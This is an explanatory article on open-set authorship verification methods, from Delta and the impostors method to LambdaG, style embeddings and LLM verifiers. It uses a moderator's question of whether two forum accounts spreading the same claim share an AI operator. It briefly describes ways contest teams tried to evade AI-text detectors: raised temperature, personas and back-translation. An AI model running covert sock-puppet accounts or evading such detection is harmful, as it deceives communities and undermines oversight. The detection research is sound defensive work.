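# Open-set authorship verification for linking AI-run accounts and tracing text to its source model

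## What is open-set authorship verification?

Authorship verification is the task of deciding from writing style whether two texts, or two sets of texts, have the same author. It is open-set when the true author may be someone the investigator has never considered. Literary scholars and forensic linguists developed the methods on human writing, and researchers now also try them on AI-generated text.

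Suppose two accounts on a small town's forum, Harbourlight and mk1974, have each spent a month posting that the council faked its water tests. They joined a week apart and never reply to each other, and other members have begun to treat them as independent witnesses. The moderator wonders whether one writer is behind both. She has little to go on except about sixty posts from one account and forty from the other.

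Comparing the posts for habits of wording is stylometry, the measurement of writing style, usually to learn who wrote a text. It rests on the idea that each person has an idiolect, their own set of language habits. Johnson and Wright, in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, quote the linguist Malcolm Coulthard's view that all native speakers have "their own distinct and individual version of the language". They also report that linguists increasingly worry the idea is too abstract to be of practical use. In practice, stylometrists measure narrower features. The ones that work best are the rates of function words (common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but") and of short runs of two to four characters, which pick up much of the same information.

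Function words suit the moderator's problem because both accounts write about the same topic. Both will use "water" and "council" often, whoever is typing, whereas the rate of "but" depends little on topic. Genre matters more. Nini (2023), in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, cites evidence that genre affects function words more than authorship does, and adds that after thousands of attempts nobody has found a feature that stays constant for every author across time and genre. A forum post and a formal letter by one person may therefore look less alike than two people's forum posts.

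### Verification, attribution and linking

When the moderator asks whether Harbourlight and mk1974 have the same author, she is asking a verification question. If she instead suspected that Harbourlight was one of five members she banned last year, and wanted to know which, she would need authorship attribution, which is choosing the author of a text from a list of candidates. If she had no particular suspicion and searched all 3,000 accounts on the forum for any that share a writer, she would be linking accounts. Linking usually means running a verification method over a very large number of pairs, which creates many more opportunities for coincidental matches.

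Her list of five is a closed set only if she can rule out everybody else. A closed-set method returns a name from the list whether or not the right name is on it, and even a correct name can be weakly supported. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) gives an example based on a lawsuit that the games company Machine Zone brought against the anonymous author of a hostile review on the job site Glassdoor. Wang imagined the company comparing the review with its employees' work documents, and simulated this with about 6,500 words of writing from each of 17 volunteers. A standard classifier using function words ranked the true author first, with a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. The classifier would still have ranked somebody first if the true author had not been among the 17.

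Verification has no such list of candidates. If Harbourlight's writer is not also mk1974, mk1974 could be anyone, and the moderator cannot collect writing samples from everyone. In *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason verification is harder than attribution, which typically works very well with fewer than 20 candidates, even on short samples.

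### From the Federalist papers to AI detection

The study that established function words as evidence of authorship concerned the *Federalist* papers, 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 in support of the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to twelve of them. Their styles were close, with sentences averaging 34.55 words in Hamilton's undisputed papers and 34.59 in Madison's. But Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, found that Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton should contain about six. If it contains none, the simplest statistical model of rare events makes that absence roughly 290 times as probable for Madison as for Hamilton. Relying on one word is risky, though. The edition they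 used had omitted an "upon" from No. 58, and restoring it cut the odds in Madison's favor for that paper by a factor of about sixteen. So they combined thirty words, and the results favored Madison for all twelve papers. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after corrections. Mosteller and Wallace did not take their largest odds at face value, because such calculations don't account for the chance that one man heavily revised the other's draft, or for a plain blunder. They were also choosing only between Hamilton and Madison. No. 20, which the two wrote jointly, gave muddled results, perhaps because Madison had borrowed much of it from a third author, Sir William Temple.

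Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, starts the history of forensic authorship analysis in 1968 with Jan Svartvik's study of the confession of Timothy Evans, a largely illiterate man whom Britain had hanged in 1950. Svartvik found that the contested passages had more of the clause types associated with police language. In the 1990s Coulthard compared another confession, Derek Bentley's, with 1.5 million words of ordinary speech. The confession favoured "I then", which is typical of police statements, where most people say "then I". The ordinary speech served as a reference population, meaning texts by other people that show whether a habit is common or rare. A graphical technique called CUSUM helped defence teams in several cases and convinced the Court of Appeal in London in 1991, but at least five academic studies later found it seriously flawed. The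 field lacked routine testing on cases with known answers. Much of that testing has since come from PAN, a workshop series whose organisers set a problem, collect software from competing teams and score it all on the same texts. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, count 82 such tasks since 2007. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2013* (2013) set verification as a more demanding alternative to picking an author from a short list. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2021* (2021) used "open-set" in its own sense, to mean that the test authors and topics were absent from the training data, so a good score under that label shows that a method copes with unfamiliar writers.

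In 2024 PAN replaced its verification series with a contest in detecting AI-written text, and *Overview of PAN 2024* (2024) describes detection as itself a verification task. Bevendorff and colleagues give the argument for this in *The Two Paradigms*. A classifier trained to separate one human writer, A, from a language model must assign text by a second human, B, to either A or the model. If it chooses the model, B is falsely accused. Adding B to the training data fixes the problem only for B. Their own tests show that the simple two-way approach still does well, because most model text differs greatly from typical human writing. The case for verification therefore rests partly on a forecast that models will come to write more like people, and it gets stronger as they do.

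### Counting the errors

A verification method usually gives each pair of texts a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A false positive is a pair by different authors that is counted as a match, and a false negative is a pair by the same author that is not. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

The same terms apply to AI detection, where a positive answer means "AI wrote this". PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) gives counts for a simple classifier that works from weighted word counts:

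| True source | Classified as human | Classified as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human (1,277 texts) | 1,211 | 66 |
| AI (2,312 texts) | 27 | 2,285 |

The false positive rate is 66 out of 1,277, or 5.2%. Recall, the share of AI texts that the classifier caught, is 2,285 out of 2,312, or 98.8%. Precision, the share of its positive answers that were right, is 2,285 out of 2,351, or 97.2%. For linked accounts, precision is the share of reported links that are true, and recall is the share of true links that are reported.

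Precision depends on the mix of texts as well as the classifier. Here AI texts outnumber human ones by almost two to one. With 10 AI texts among 1,000 human ones and the same error rates, the classifier would flag about 52 human texts along with the 10 AI texts, and precision would drop to about 16%.

Researchers often report AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier in the table reached 0.996, and another of PAN's baselines, which relies on file compression, reached 0.786. The moderator can't use AUC to decide where to put her threshold. A raw score also doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. For that, forensic scientists prefer a likelihood ratio,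 which is how much more probable the evidence is if the sources are the same than if they differ.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same request can produce different wording each time. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software pick less probable tokens more often. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, raised the temperature of DeepSeek R1 in the hope of confusing detectors, and found that 1.1 was the highest value that still gave sensible text.

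The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, which teaches it to write in many styles to some extent. Later training on example answers and on ratings of the model's own output shapes how polite it usually is, how it lays out an answer, and which words it overuses. Some of these habits are easy to measure. In *The Two Paradigms*, Bevendorff and colleagues found that words in model-written text averaged at least 5.4 characters in three collections of news and essays, compared with about 5.1 in human text. The difference was negligible in larger collections of mixed genres.

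An operator can then change a model's writing style with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it writes. These instructions can be quite specific. For the 2025 PAN task, Bevendorff and colleagues had one model read human essays and turn each writer's quirks into directions, such as using very short sentences or adding spelling mistakes. They then had 14 models write by following those directions. They also asked two models to write like a seven-year-old.

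### Four meanings of "the author"

Now suppose an AI system wrote every post from both Harbourlight and mk1974. The moderator's question of whether one writer is behind both accounts could then mean more than one thing.

Human-written texts can also have more than one author. Grant's *Approaching questions in forensic authorship analysis* borrows a scheme from the literary scholar Harold Love that separates supplying earlier material, composing the wording, putting one's name to the text and revising it, each of which may be done by a different person. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (Iakovlev and Littvay, 2026) studied Donald Trump's tweets from the 2016 campaign on the hypothesis that Trump wrote those sent from an Android phone and staff wrote those sent from an iPhone. If so, several people wrote under one name on the same account.

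For an AI-run account, "the author" may mean the source model, the language model that generated the text. This sense is closest to what Love calls composing, because the model determines the wording. But a popular model has many unrelated customers, and the same stylistic patterns appear in the text it generates for all of them.

It may also mean the persona, the character and manner that the system prompt tells the model to adopt. Harbourlight could seem to readers to be a chatty retired nurse and mk1974 a curt engineer, even though one model wrote both. Experiments are needed to show how much of the model can be detected through a persona. In the 2025 contest, one team had the model Qwen3-8B write in a range of personas, and the competing detectors missed on average only 8% of those texts, against 61% when the team translated the same model's output into another language and back. This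 is only a small hint, because there were 22 texts per method and the detectors only had to tell AI from human, which is easier than naming the model.

A third candidate is the agent account, an online account where an AI system writes and sends the posts. It has a login and a posting history. If Harbourlight's operator switches it to a different model, the account continues under the same name, but its wording comes from the new model.

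Finally, the operator is the person or organisation that sets up and directs one or more agent accounts. The moderator generally wants to identify the operator, who decided to raise the water tests on the forum twice. But writing style gives the least direct evidence about the operator, who may have written only the system prompt, which forum members never see.

If the posts from Harbourlight and mk1974 are very alike, they may come from one operator with two accounts, or just as easily from two strangers who use the same model and are both angry about the water. If the posts are nothing alike, one operator could still be running both accounts, with a different model and persona for each.

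## How do verification methods compare two texts?

A verification method's score for two texts means little without a standard to compare it with. If software reports a similarity of 0.7 between Harbourlight and mk1974, the moderator still needs to know how similar posts on her forum usually are when they come from two different people, and when they come from one. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by where they get that standard. Unary methods take it from the known author's texts alone. Binary-intrinsic methods learn it from training pairs already labelled as same-author or different-author. Binary-extrinsic methods bring in writing by other people and check whether the known author's writing is closer to the disputed text than theirs is.

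All of these methods can answer "different" without a sample from the true author, so they can all work in an open set. The moderator can find that mk1974 did not write Harbourlight's posts, even without learning who did. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) points out that a likelihood ratio requires the probability of the evidence if somebody else wrote the text, but unary methods have no information about anybody else.

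### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows introduced Delta in 2002, and it is still a common starting point. It uses the most frequent words in a collection of texts, usually between 50 and 500 of them according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). Raw rates would make a poor comparison, because "the" is so common that its rate can differ by several per thousand words between any two texts, while a difference of two per thousand in "but" is large. Delta therefore converts each rate to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for the collection:

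z = (rate in the text − average rate in the collection) ÷ standard deviation in the collection

Delta is then the average gap between the two texts' z-scores, ignoring the sign, over n words:

Delta = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) ÷ n

Here is an invented example with three words and a third forum member for comparison. The rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Forum average | Standard deviation | Harbourlight | mk1974 | Third member |
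|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 49 | 6 | 52 (+0.5) | 46 (−0.5) | 52 (+0.5) |
| of | 22 | 4 | 20 (−0.5) | 24 (+0.5) | 20 (−0.5) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 9 (+2.0) | 8 (+1.5) | 4 (−0.5) |

Between Harbourlight and mk1974 the gaps are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, so Delta is 2.5 ÷ 3, or 0.83. Between Harbourlight and the third member the gaps are 0, 0 and 2.5, so Delta is again 0.83. But Harbourlight and mk1974 both use "but" unusually often, and the third member does not. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) shows why Delta does not reflect how unusual a shared habit is. The formula subtracts the same forum average from both texts' rates, so the average cancels out, and only the difference in rates and the standard deviation affect the result.

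A variant called Cosine Delta does use the average. It treats each text's z-scores as an arrow and measures the angle between the arrows, so two texts are close when they depart from the average in the same direction. On its scale from 0 to 2, the example's Harbourlight and mk1974 are 0.29 apart, while Harbourlight and the third member are 1.27 apart. Pronin and Kazartsev tested several variants on novels in English, French and German, and Cosine Delta was among the most consistent at grouping books by author. They also break each distance down by word, which lets an analyst see, for instance, that "but" accounts for the whole gap between Harbourlight and the third member.

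Delta is best suited to choosing among candidates. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) compares the novel with books by Mary Shelley, her husband Percy, her father William Godwin and several others, using 200 frequent words and excluding pronouns and any word that appeared in fewer than 70% of the texts. Delta was 0.642 for Mary Shelley's other novels, 0.840 for Godwin and 0.938 for Percy Shelley's prose. This clearly ranks Mary Shelley as the closest of the three, but the formula gives no threshold for deciding that 0.642 means "same author" and 0.840 means "different author". *Is Luke the Author* gives a formula that turns Deltas into probabilities, but these must add up to 1 across the listed candidates, so they cannot account for an author who is not on the list. To use Delta for verification, the moderator could split each regular member's posts into two halves,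 measure Delta within and between members, and choose a threshold from the results.

### Runs of characters and words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters or words. For example, "but the" contains the character 3-grams "but", "ut ", "t t", " th" and "the". Delta and other distances can use n-gram rates instead of word rates. Suddaby and Ross explain that an analyst who wants a thousand features soon runs out of frequent words that are unrelated to the topic, while common character n-grams are far more numerous because they can cross word boundaries. Character n-grams also capture word endings and, if the analyst leaves it in, punctuation, which helps with short informal posts.

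Delta standardises the rates of its features and weights them equally, but a trained classifier can learn better weights. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) measured more than 4,000 features in each text, subtracted one text's values from the other's, and trained a classifier on the differences. The classifier might learn that a gap in semicolon use is stronger evidence than a gap in the rate of "of". Because it learns from differences between texts rather than the habits of named people, it can compare texts by writers who were absent from its training data.

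All these methods need enough text to estimate rates, but in a short message most n-grams occur once or not at all. N-gram tracing records only whether each n-gram is present. Forensic linguists devised it to study the Bixby letter, a 139-word letter signed by Abraham Lincoln that some historians credited to his secretary John Hay, and their analysis pointed to Hay. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) uses a version for verification, with n-grams of nine characters, such as "it has to". It measures overlap with the Simpson coefficient, the number of distinct n-grams the two texts share divided by the number in the text that has fewer. If Harbourlight's posts contain 2,000 distinct 9-grams, mk1974's contain 12,000, and 500 appear in both, the score is 500 ÷ 2,000, or 0.25. A longer sample from mk1974 would offer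 more chances of a match whoever wrote it, so scores are comparable only between samples of similar length.

Compression gives another measure of shared wording. A file compressor shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts by one author should compress better together than two texts by different authors. Nini and colleagues describe a successful method of this kind, COAV, which compresses each text separately and then the two joined. Suppose two accounts' posts shrink to 400 and 900 bytes separately, and to 1,210 bytes when joined, a saving of 90 bytes. COAV divides the saving by the geometric mean of the separate sizes, here 600, and subtracts the result from 1, giving a dissimilarity of 0.85. It sets its threshold from training pairs, and it runs much faster than its main rival, the impostors method.

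### The impostors method

*Determining if two documents are written by the same author* (Koppel and Winter, 2014) presents the impostors method. The method repeatedly samples features and checks whether one document can be used to select the other from a set of "impostors", which are texts by other people.

Suppose the moderator collects posts by 40 other members as impostors and takes the 1,000 most common character 4-grams as features. In each round, a program picks 500 of the features and 20 of the impostors at random. Using only those features, it measures the distance from Harbourlight's posts to mk1974's and to each chosen impostor's. mk1974 wins the round only by being closer than all 20. After 100 rounds the results might look like this:

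| Round | Distance to mk1974 | Distance to nearest impostor | Does mk1974 win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.73 | No |
| … | … | … | … |
| All 100 | | | 72 wins |

The score is 72 ÷ 100, or 0.72. Changing the features each round guards against a resemblance that depends on only a few of them. If the two accounts were close only because both kept writing "water board", mk1974 would tend to lose in rounds that left out most of that phrase. A resemblance based on many small habits would still show up in most rounds.

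If mk1974 were no more like Harbourlight than a typical member, it would win about one round in 21, or five in 100. But a score of 0.72 doesn't mean a 72% probability of shared authorship, because the 100 rounds reuse the same posts and so aren't independent tests, and an innocent member who happens to write like Harbourlight would also win many of them. The score needs a threshold set using cases with known answers. Suddaby and Ross tuned theirs on nineteenth-century books. With words as features, they treated scores below 0.20 as different authors and scores above 0.78 as the same author, and drew no conclusion in between. With character 3-grams, the limits were 0.38 and 0.61. A score of 0.72 would therefore be inconclusive using words but indicate the same author using 3-grams, and neither pair of limits was tuned for forum posts.

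In their own test, Mary Shelley won all 100 rounds for *Frankenstein*, Godwin scored 0.07 or 0.05 depending on the features, and Percy Shelley scored 0. They then ran the same test on eleven undisputed works by the Shelleys, and each scored 1 for its real author. They warn that an author with many books in the collection has an advantage, because any one of those books can win the round.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of impostors. Nini and colleagues cite tests in which it reached 92% accuracy on chat logs when the impostors were also chat logs, but only 54% when they were business emails or academic articles. This is probably because chat logs by different people resemble each other more than they resemble academic articles, so the method attributes the text to the suspect too readily. Koppel and Winter found that about 200 impostors gathered through web searches could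 make up for not matching the genre, and that the method could work on texts as short as 500 words.

The impostors must also be people other than the writer under investigation. *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017) lists this requirement among the method's drawbacks, along with its long running time. Oren Halvani and Lukas Graner, in *POSNoise* (2020), drew impostors from the collections they were testing and wrote that they could not guarantee that different user names meant different people. This problem is acute in investigations of duplicate accounts. If the writer behind Harbourlight and mk1974 also ran a third account, and the moderator used it as an impostor, it would win some of the rounds and lower mk1974's score.

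A later version, the ranking-based impostors method, relaxes the all-or-nothing rule. It favours the impostors most like the known author and records where the suspect ranks among them, so coming second counts for more than coming fiftieth. Zeng and Nini ran it with 300 features, 100 impostors and 25 rounds.

### When topic passes for style

Harbourlight and mk1974 both write about water tests, while most of the 40 impostors probably write about parking and football, so mk1974 could win round after round because of its subject. Character n-grams make this effect easy to miss. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in grammatical phrases such as "of the" and "if that" but also in "elf theme" and "grief therapy". A method could match two texts because both are about grief therapy, and an analyst looking at a list of four-character fragments might not notice.

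If each author in the training data mostly sticks to one subject, a trained classifier can score well by learning that a shared subject means a shared author. It will then fail when one person writes about two subjects, or when two people write about the same one.

The moderator can reduce the problem by choosing impostors who also post about the water tests. She can also mask content words before making any comparison. TextDistortion, an early masking method, replaces every word outside a list of the most frequent ones with an asterisk. POSNoise, from Halvani and Graner, replaces words that carry topic with their part of speech and keeps function words and punctuation. Take the sentence "The council faked the tests, but the mayor lied." It becomes:

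- with TextDistortion: "The \* \* the \*, but the \* \*."
- with POSNoise: "The N V the N, but the N V."

Someone complaining about parking could produce the same masked sentences, so a match no longer depends on the topic being water. Nini and colleagues report one test, on a large collection with varied topics and settings, where methods based on unmasked short n-grams did no better than chance. In that test, TextDistortion worked as well as a neural network trained to separate content from style, and it used a fraction of the computation.

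Masking also removes information. Halvani and Graner found that POSNoise clearly improved results when texts came from different domains but often worsened them when texts came from the same domain. Results may have worsened partly because methods could no longer match texts by topic instead of style, and partly because masking hid real differences in vocabulary between authors.

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small language model on books by each of eight novelists, then checked which model best predicted a book left out of training. With the full text, the right author's model always predicted it best. When they repeated the experiment on masked books, the models reliably picked up author-specific patterns for six of the eight novelists with only content words left, five with only function words, and three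 with only parts of speech. Vocabulary therefore carried at least as much information about authorship as grammar in this test, though a novelist's recurring characters and settings may explain part of that. The moderator could not use this approach, because each model needed about 643,000 tokens of one person's writing.

It is also unclear whether anyone can completely separate style from content. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that many features supposed to be independent of topic vary with it.

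### LambdaG

Nini and colleagues introduced LambdaG in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*. The method first uses POSNoise to mask content words, then measures how much better a model of the suspect's grammar predicts the questioned text than models of other people's grammar do. It is based on the idea that people store habitual sequences of words as ready-made units, and that each person's stock of units is different.

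To test whether mk1974 wrote Harbourlight's posts, the program first builds a grammar model from mk1974's masked posts. This simple language model estimates the probability of each token from up to nine tokens before it in the same sentence. If a long sequence does not appear in those posts, the model uses shorter ones, so an unfamiliar phrase does not get a probability of zero.

The program then builds reference models from other people's masked writing. Each model uses as many sentences as mk1974's sample contains, drawn at random from many authors. Nini and colleagues used 100 of these models, though in most of their collections accuracy stopped improving at about 30.

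Finally, it goes through Harbourlight's posts token by token. With r reference models, the score for a token is:

λ(token) = average over the r reference models of log [ P(token | preceding tokens; suspect's model) ÷ P(token | preceding tokens; reference model) ]

Barlow and colleagues illustrate this with "the cow jumped over the moon", which masking turns into "the N V over the N". Suppose mk1974's model gives "over" a probability of 0.04 after "the N V", and every reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 4, and its logarithm to base 10 is 0.60. If the next word, "the", has a probability of 0.3 in mk1974's model and 0.6 in the reference models, its score is −0.30. Together the two words contribute 0.30, the logarithm of 2, so they count as evidence of about 2 to 1 for mk1974. The score for the whole text is the sum over all its tokens. The program can colour each token by its score,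 so the moderator can see which phrases produced the result. Building the model from Harbourlight's posts and testing it on mk1974's would give a somewhat different result.

The total has the form of a log-likelihood ratio, but its size is misleading. A value of 4 should mean that the text is 10,000 times as probable if the suspect wrote it as if someone else did. Barlow and colleagues found many raw scores between 50 and 100, and one of 3,321.84. They suspect that repetition inflates the scores, because the sum counts every token as new evidence, even though a writer's sixth use of a favourite construction adds little to the first five.

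The usual remedy is calibration, which adjusts scores so that the stated strength of evidence matches how often it proves right. This requires a separate set of text pairs with known answers, from conditions like those of the case. Barlow and colleagues propose two corrections that need no such pairs. One divides the raw score by the square root of the number of tokens in the questioned text. The other multiplies the raw score by the fraction of those tokens that occur only once, which reduces scores more for repetitive texts. For a 900-token text with a raw score of 60, the first correction gives 60 ÷ 30 = 2, or 100 to 1. If 27 of the tokens occur only once, the second gives 60 × 27 ÷ 900 = 1.8, or about 63 to 1. Across fifteen collections, the second correction beat standard calibration in about 45% of tests, and when it lost, it was within 5% more than half the time. A moderator with no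 labelled pairs could reasonably use it, although she would still need the reference texts.

In Nini and colleagues' tests on twelve collections, LambdaG was the most accurate method on seven and second on four. The inventors ran these tests themselves, but they compared LambdaG with seven other methods, including the impostors method on masked text. Masking raised LambdaG's accuracy on all twelve collections, by 0.5 to 8 percentage points, even though it removed most of the vocabulary. Masking words with asterisks instead of their parts of speech changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction, so most of the accuracy seems to come from function words and punctuation.

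### Style embeddings

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts by the same author. It learns which features to use from a large collection of texts labelled by author, so nobody has to choose them in advance.

In LUAR, a widely used example from 2021, the program splits a text into segments and samples a short passage from each. A pretrained language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and further layers combine these into one list for the author's sample. STAR, a later system, also uses a neural network trained to group texts by author. To compare two accounts, the program takes the cosine similarity of their lists x and y:

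cosine similarity = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) ÷ (length of x × length of y)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The training is contrastive, which means that it pulls texts by one author together and pushes texts by different authors apart. The program takes a text, a second text by the same author and several by others, and computes the similarities. A common form of the training objective is to minimise:

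loss = −ln [ e^(s/τ) ÷ (e^(s/τ) + the sum of e^(d/τ) over the other authors' texts) ]

Here s is the similarity to the same author's text, d is the similarity to another author's text, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. With τ = 0.1, if the same author's text has a similarity of 0.4 and two texts by other authors have 0.5 and 0.1, the fraction in brackets is about 0.27 and the loss is 1.33. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. If the similarities become 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to about 0.01.

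After training, the network can embed a text by anyone, including a new forum member, and the moderator only needs to fit a threshold. Kiefer and colleagues did this with an embedding model trained on 36 languages. They left the network unchanged and picked the threshold that gave the largest gap between recall and the false positive rate on their own pairs. Embeddings are also quick at scale. To compare 3,000 accounts with one another, the program runs the network 3,000 times and then does simple arithmetic on about 4.5 million pairs.

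Contrastive training teaches a model to use anything that distinguishes authors, including their favourite subjects. Developers have tried to counter this with harder training examples. Miralles-González and colleagues describe one system that takes the contrasting texts by other authors from the same conversation, which makes topic less useful, and another that trains on near-exact paraphrases in different styles.

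Masking is harder to apply here, because these networks learned from ordinary text. Zeng and Nini left the text unmasked for that reason. Nini and colleagues tried both, adapting LUAR once to normal text and once to masked text. The contrast between collections is striking:

| Collection | LUAR accuracy, normal text | LUAR accuracy, masked text |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 81.2% | 58.3% |
| Blogs | 90.2% | 79.2% |
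| Question-and-answer posts with topic controlled | 61.4% | 68.0% |

In the question-and-answer collection, the same-author pairs were about different topics and the different-author pairs were about the same topic. Of the twelve collections, masking helped LUAR only on this one and on business emails, where the gain was about three percentage points. Part of the drop on news and blogs may have occurred because masked text was unlike the text the network was trained on, but that cannot explain why the order reversed when topic stopped being a useful clue. If Harbourlight and mk1974 got a high LUAR score on their unmasked posts about water, the moderator should suspect that the shared topic raised the score.

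### Large language models as verifiers

The simplest way to use a large language model is to show it both texts and ask whether one person wrote them. This method needs no training pairs, and the model can answer about people it has never encountered. One version, linguistically informed prompting (LIP), adds instructions to ignore the topic and look at punctuation, phrasal verbs, rare words and occasional errors.

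A developer can instead fine-tune a model (train it further) on thousands of text pairs with known answers. Kiefer and colleagues did this with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. They used stories, reviews and forum posts from a German fan-fiction site, and took same-author pairs of forum posts from different threads so that the model could not rely on a shared discussion to match them. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1. The fine-tuned model beat both the feature-difference classifier and the embedding model on all seven test sets, reaching 0.89 on reviews. The best score on forum posts was 0.78.

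Miralles-González and colleagues found a way to use a language model without asking for its opinion or training it on authors. Their one-shot style transfer score, from October 2025, measures how much an example of one text's style helps a model predict the other text. The program first has a language model paraphrase both texts in a neutral style. It then gives a second language model the neutral version of Harbourlight's post, the real post, and the neutral version of mk1974's post, in that order. The second model writes nothing. The program reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of mk1974's real post. With t₁ and t₂ for the two texts and N for the neutral version, the score is the average per token of:

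log P( t₂ | N(t₂); t₁, N(t₁) )

The neutral version of t₂ already gives the content of t₂, so Harbourlight's example should help mainly by showing how to turn neutral wording into the author's own. The program repeats the calculation with the texts swapped and averages the two scores.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, whatever example comes first, so the raw score needs a baseline. One option is to run the model again with no example. If mk1974's post has an average log-probability of −2.1 with Harbourlight's example and −2.4 without it, the normalised score is 0.3, meaning the example made each token about 1.35 times as probable on average. The other option is to replace Harbourlight's example with anchor texts, which are unrelated samples. This comparison is stricter because almost any example of informal writing may make the post slightly easier to predict.

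The team tested both versions on eleven sets of verification problems, with fan fiction, Reddit posts and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The Reddit tests from 2023 included one where topic could give a clue and others that controlled for it. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Method | Average of 11 sets | Reddit, topic not controlled | Reddit, topic controlled (hardest task) |
|---|---|---|---|
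| Style transfer, ten anchor texts | 74.9 | 77.8 | 68.3 |
| Style transfer, no example as baseline | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| STAR | 70.2 | 79.5 | 59.8 |
| LUAR (better of two versions) | 70.0 | 80.8 | 62.3 |
| Best prompting method | 57.3 | 67.2 | 54.2 |

LUAR and STAR did better than style transfer when topic could help, and worse when it could not. This suggests that the new style-transfer score depends less on topic, as intended. The exact wording of the neutral paraphrase seems to matter little, since an ordinary paraphrase worked about as well, though rewriting the texts in the style of Shakespeare did worse.

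The style transfer scores in the table come from a model with 24 billion parameters. The anchored version's average rose with model size, from 67.4 at one billion parameters to 71.9 at eight billion and 74.9 at 24 billion. The prompting methods also ran on a 24-billion-parameter model, so their low scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do if asked directly. A more serious limitation is that the team drew the anchors from the same datasets as the test texts, which they say would not be feasible in real use. A forum moderator would have less trouble than most, since she has plenty of other members' posts, but she would again have to make sure that none came from the same writer.

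The same score can choose among candidates and reject them all if even the best falls below a threshold. On fan fiction from PAN's 2019 contest, an eight-billion-parameter model got 76% of these open-set cases right, and the best embedding model got 61%. In the closed-set version on English texts, the same eight-billion-parameter model got 89%. Style transfer is slow because the program must run a large model on every pair. For all 3,000 accounts, it would make more sense to build a shortlist with embeddings and use style transfer only on the closest pairs.

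### The methods side by side

Apart from the direct answers of a language model, the outputs below need a threshold or calibration before the moderator can act on them.

| Method | What it measures | What it needs besides the two texts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrows's Delta | Average gap in standardised word rates | A collection of texts for averages and standard deviations | Distance from 0 upwards |
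| Feature-difference classifier | Weighted gaps in thousands of features | Training pairs with known answers | Score for "same author" |
| N-gram tracing | Share of distinct n-grams in common | Nothing | Overlap from 0 to 1 |
| Compression | Saving from compressing the texts together | Nothing | Dissimilarity |
| Impostors method | Share of random rounds in which the suspect is closest | Texts by other people in the same genre | Score from 0 to 1 |
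| LambdaG | How much better the suspect's grammar predicts the text than other people's does | Masking software and reference texts in a similar genre | Uncalibrated log-likelihood ratio |
| Style embeddings | Angle between learned lists of numbers | A network trained on texts by many authors | Cosine similarity |
| Prompted language model | The model's judgement of the pair | A capable model and a prompt | Answer, sometimes with reasons |
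| Fine-tuned language model | A judgement learned from examples | Training pairs with known answers | "Same" or "different" |
| One-shot style transfer | How much one text's style helps predict the other | A language model and, for the stronger version, anchor texts | Difference in log-probability |

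## How reliable is verification on human writing, and what does a score prove?

Most tests of verification methods use English texts and vary one condition at a time. In August 2026 Kiefer and colleagues released AVShift, a German benchmark (a shared set of test problems) that varies both genre and date. It has more than 150,000 pairs of stories, reviews and forum posts, all from the German fan-fiction site whose texts the team used to fine-tune Gemma. The same person often wrote in two or three of these genres, and the texts date from 2004 to 2025.

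### Genre and length

Half the pairs in each dataset have one author and half have two, and no author appears in both the training and the test pairs. The team compared Gemma with the feature-difference classifier and the embedding model. These are the best F1 scores, which at natural length all came from Gemma:

| Genre | Average length | Texts at their natural length | Texts set to 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
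| Reviews | 184 words | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Stories | 1,358 words | 0.80 | 0.74 |
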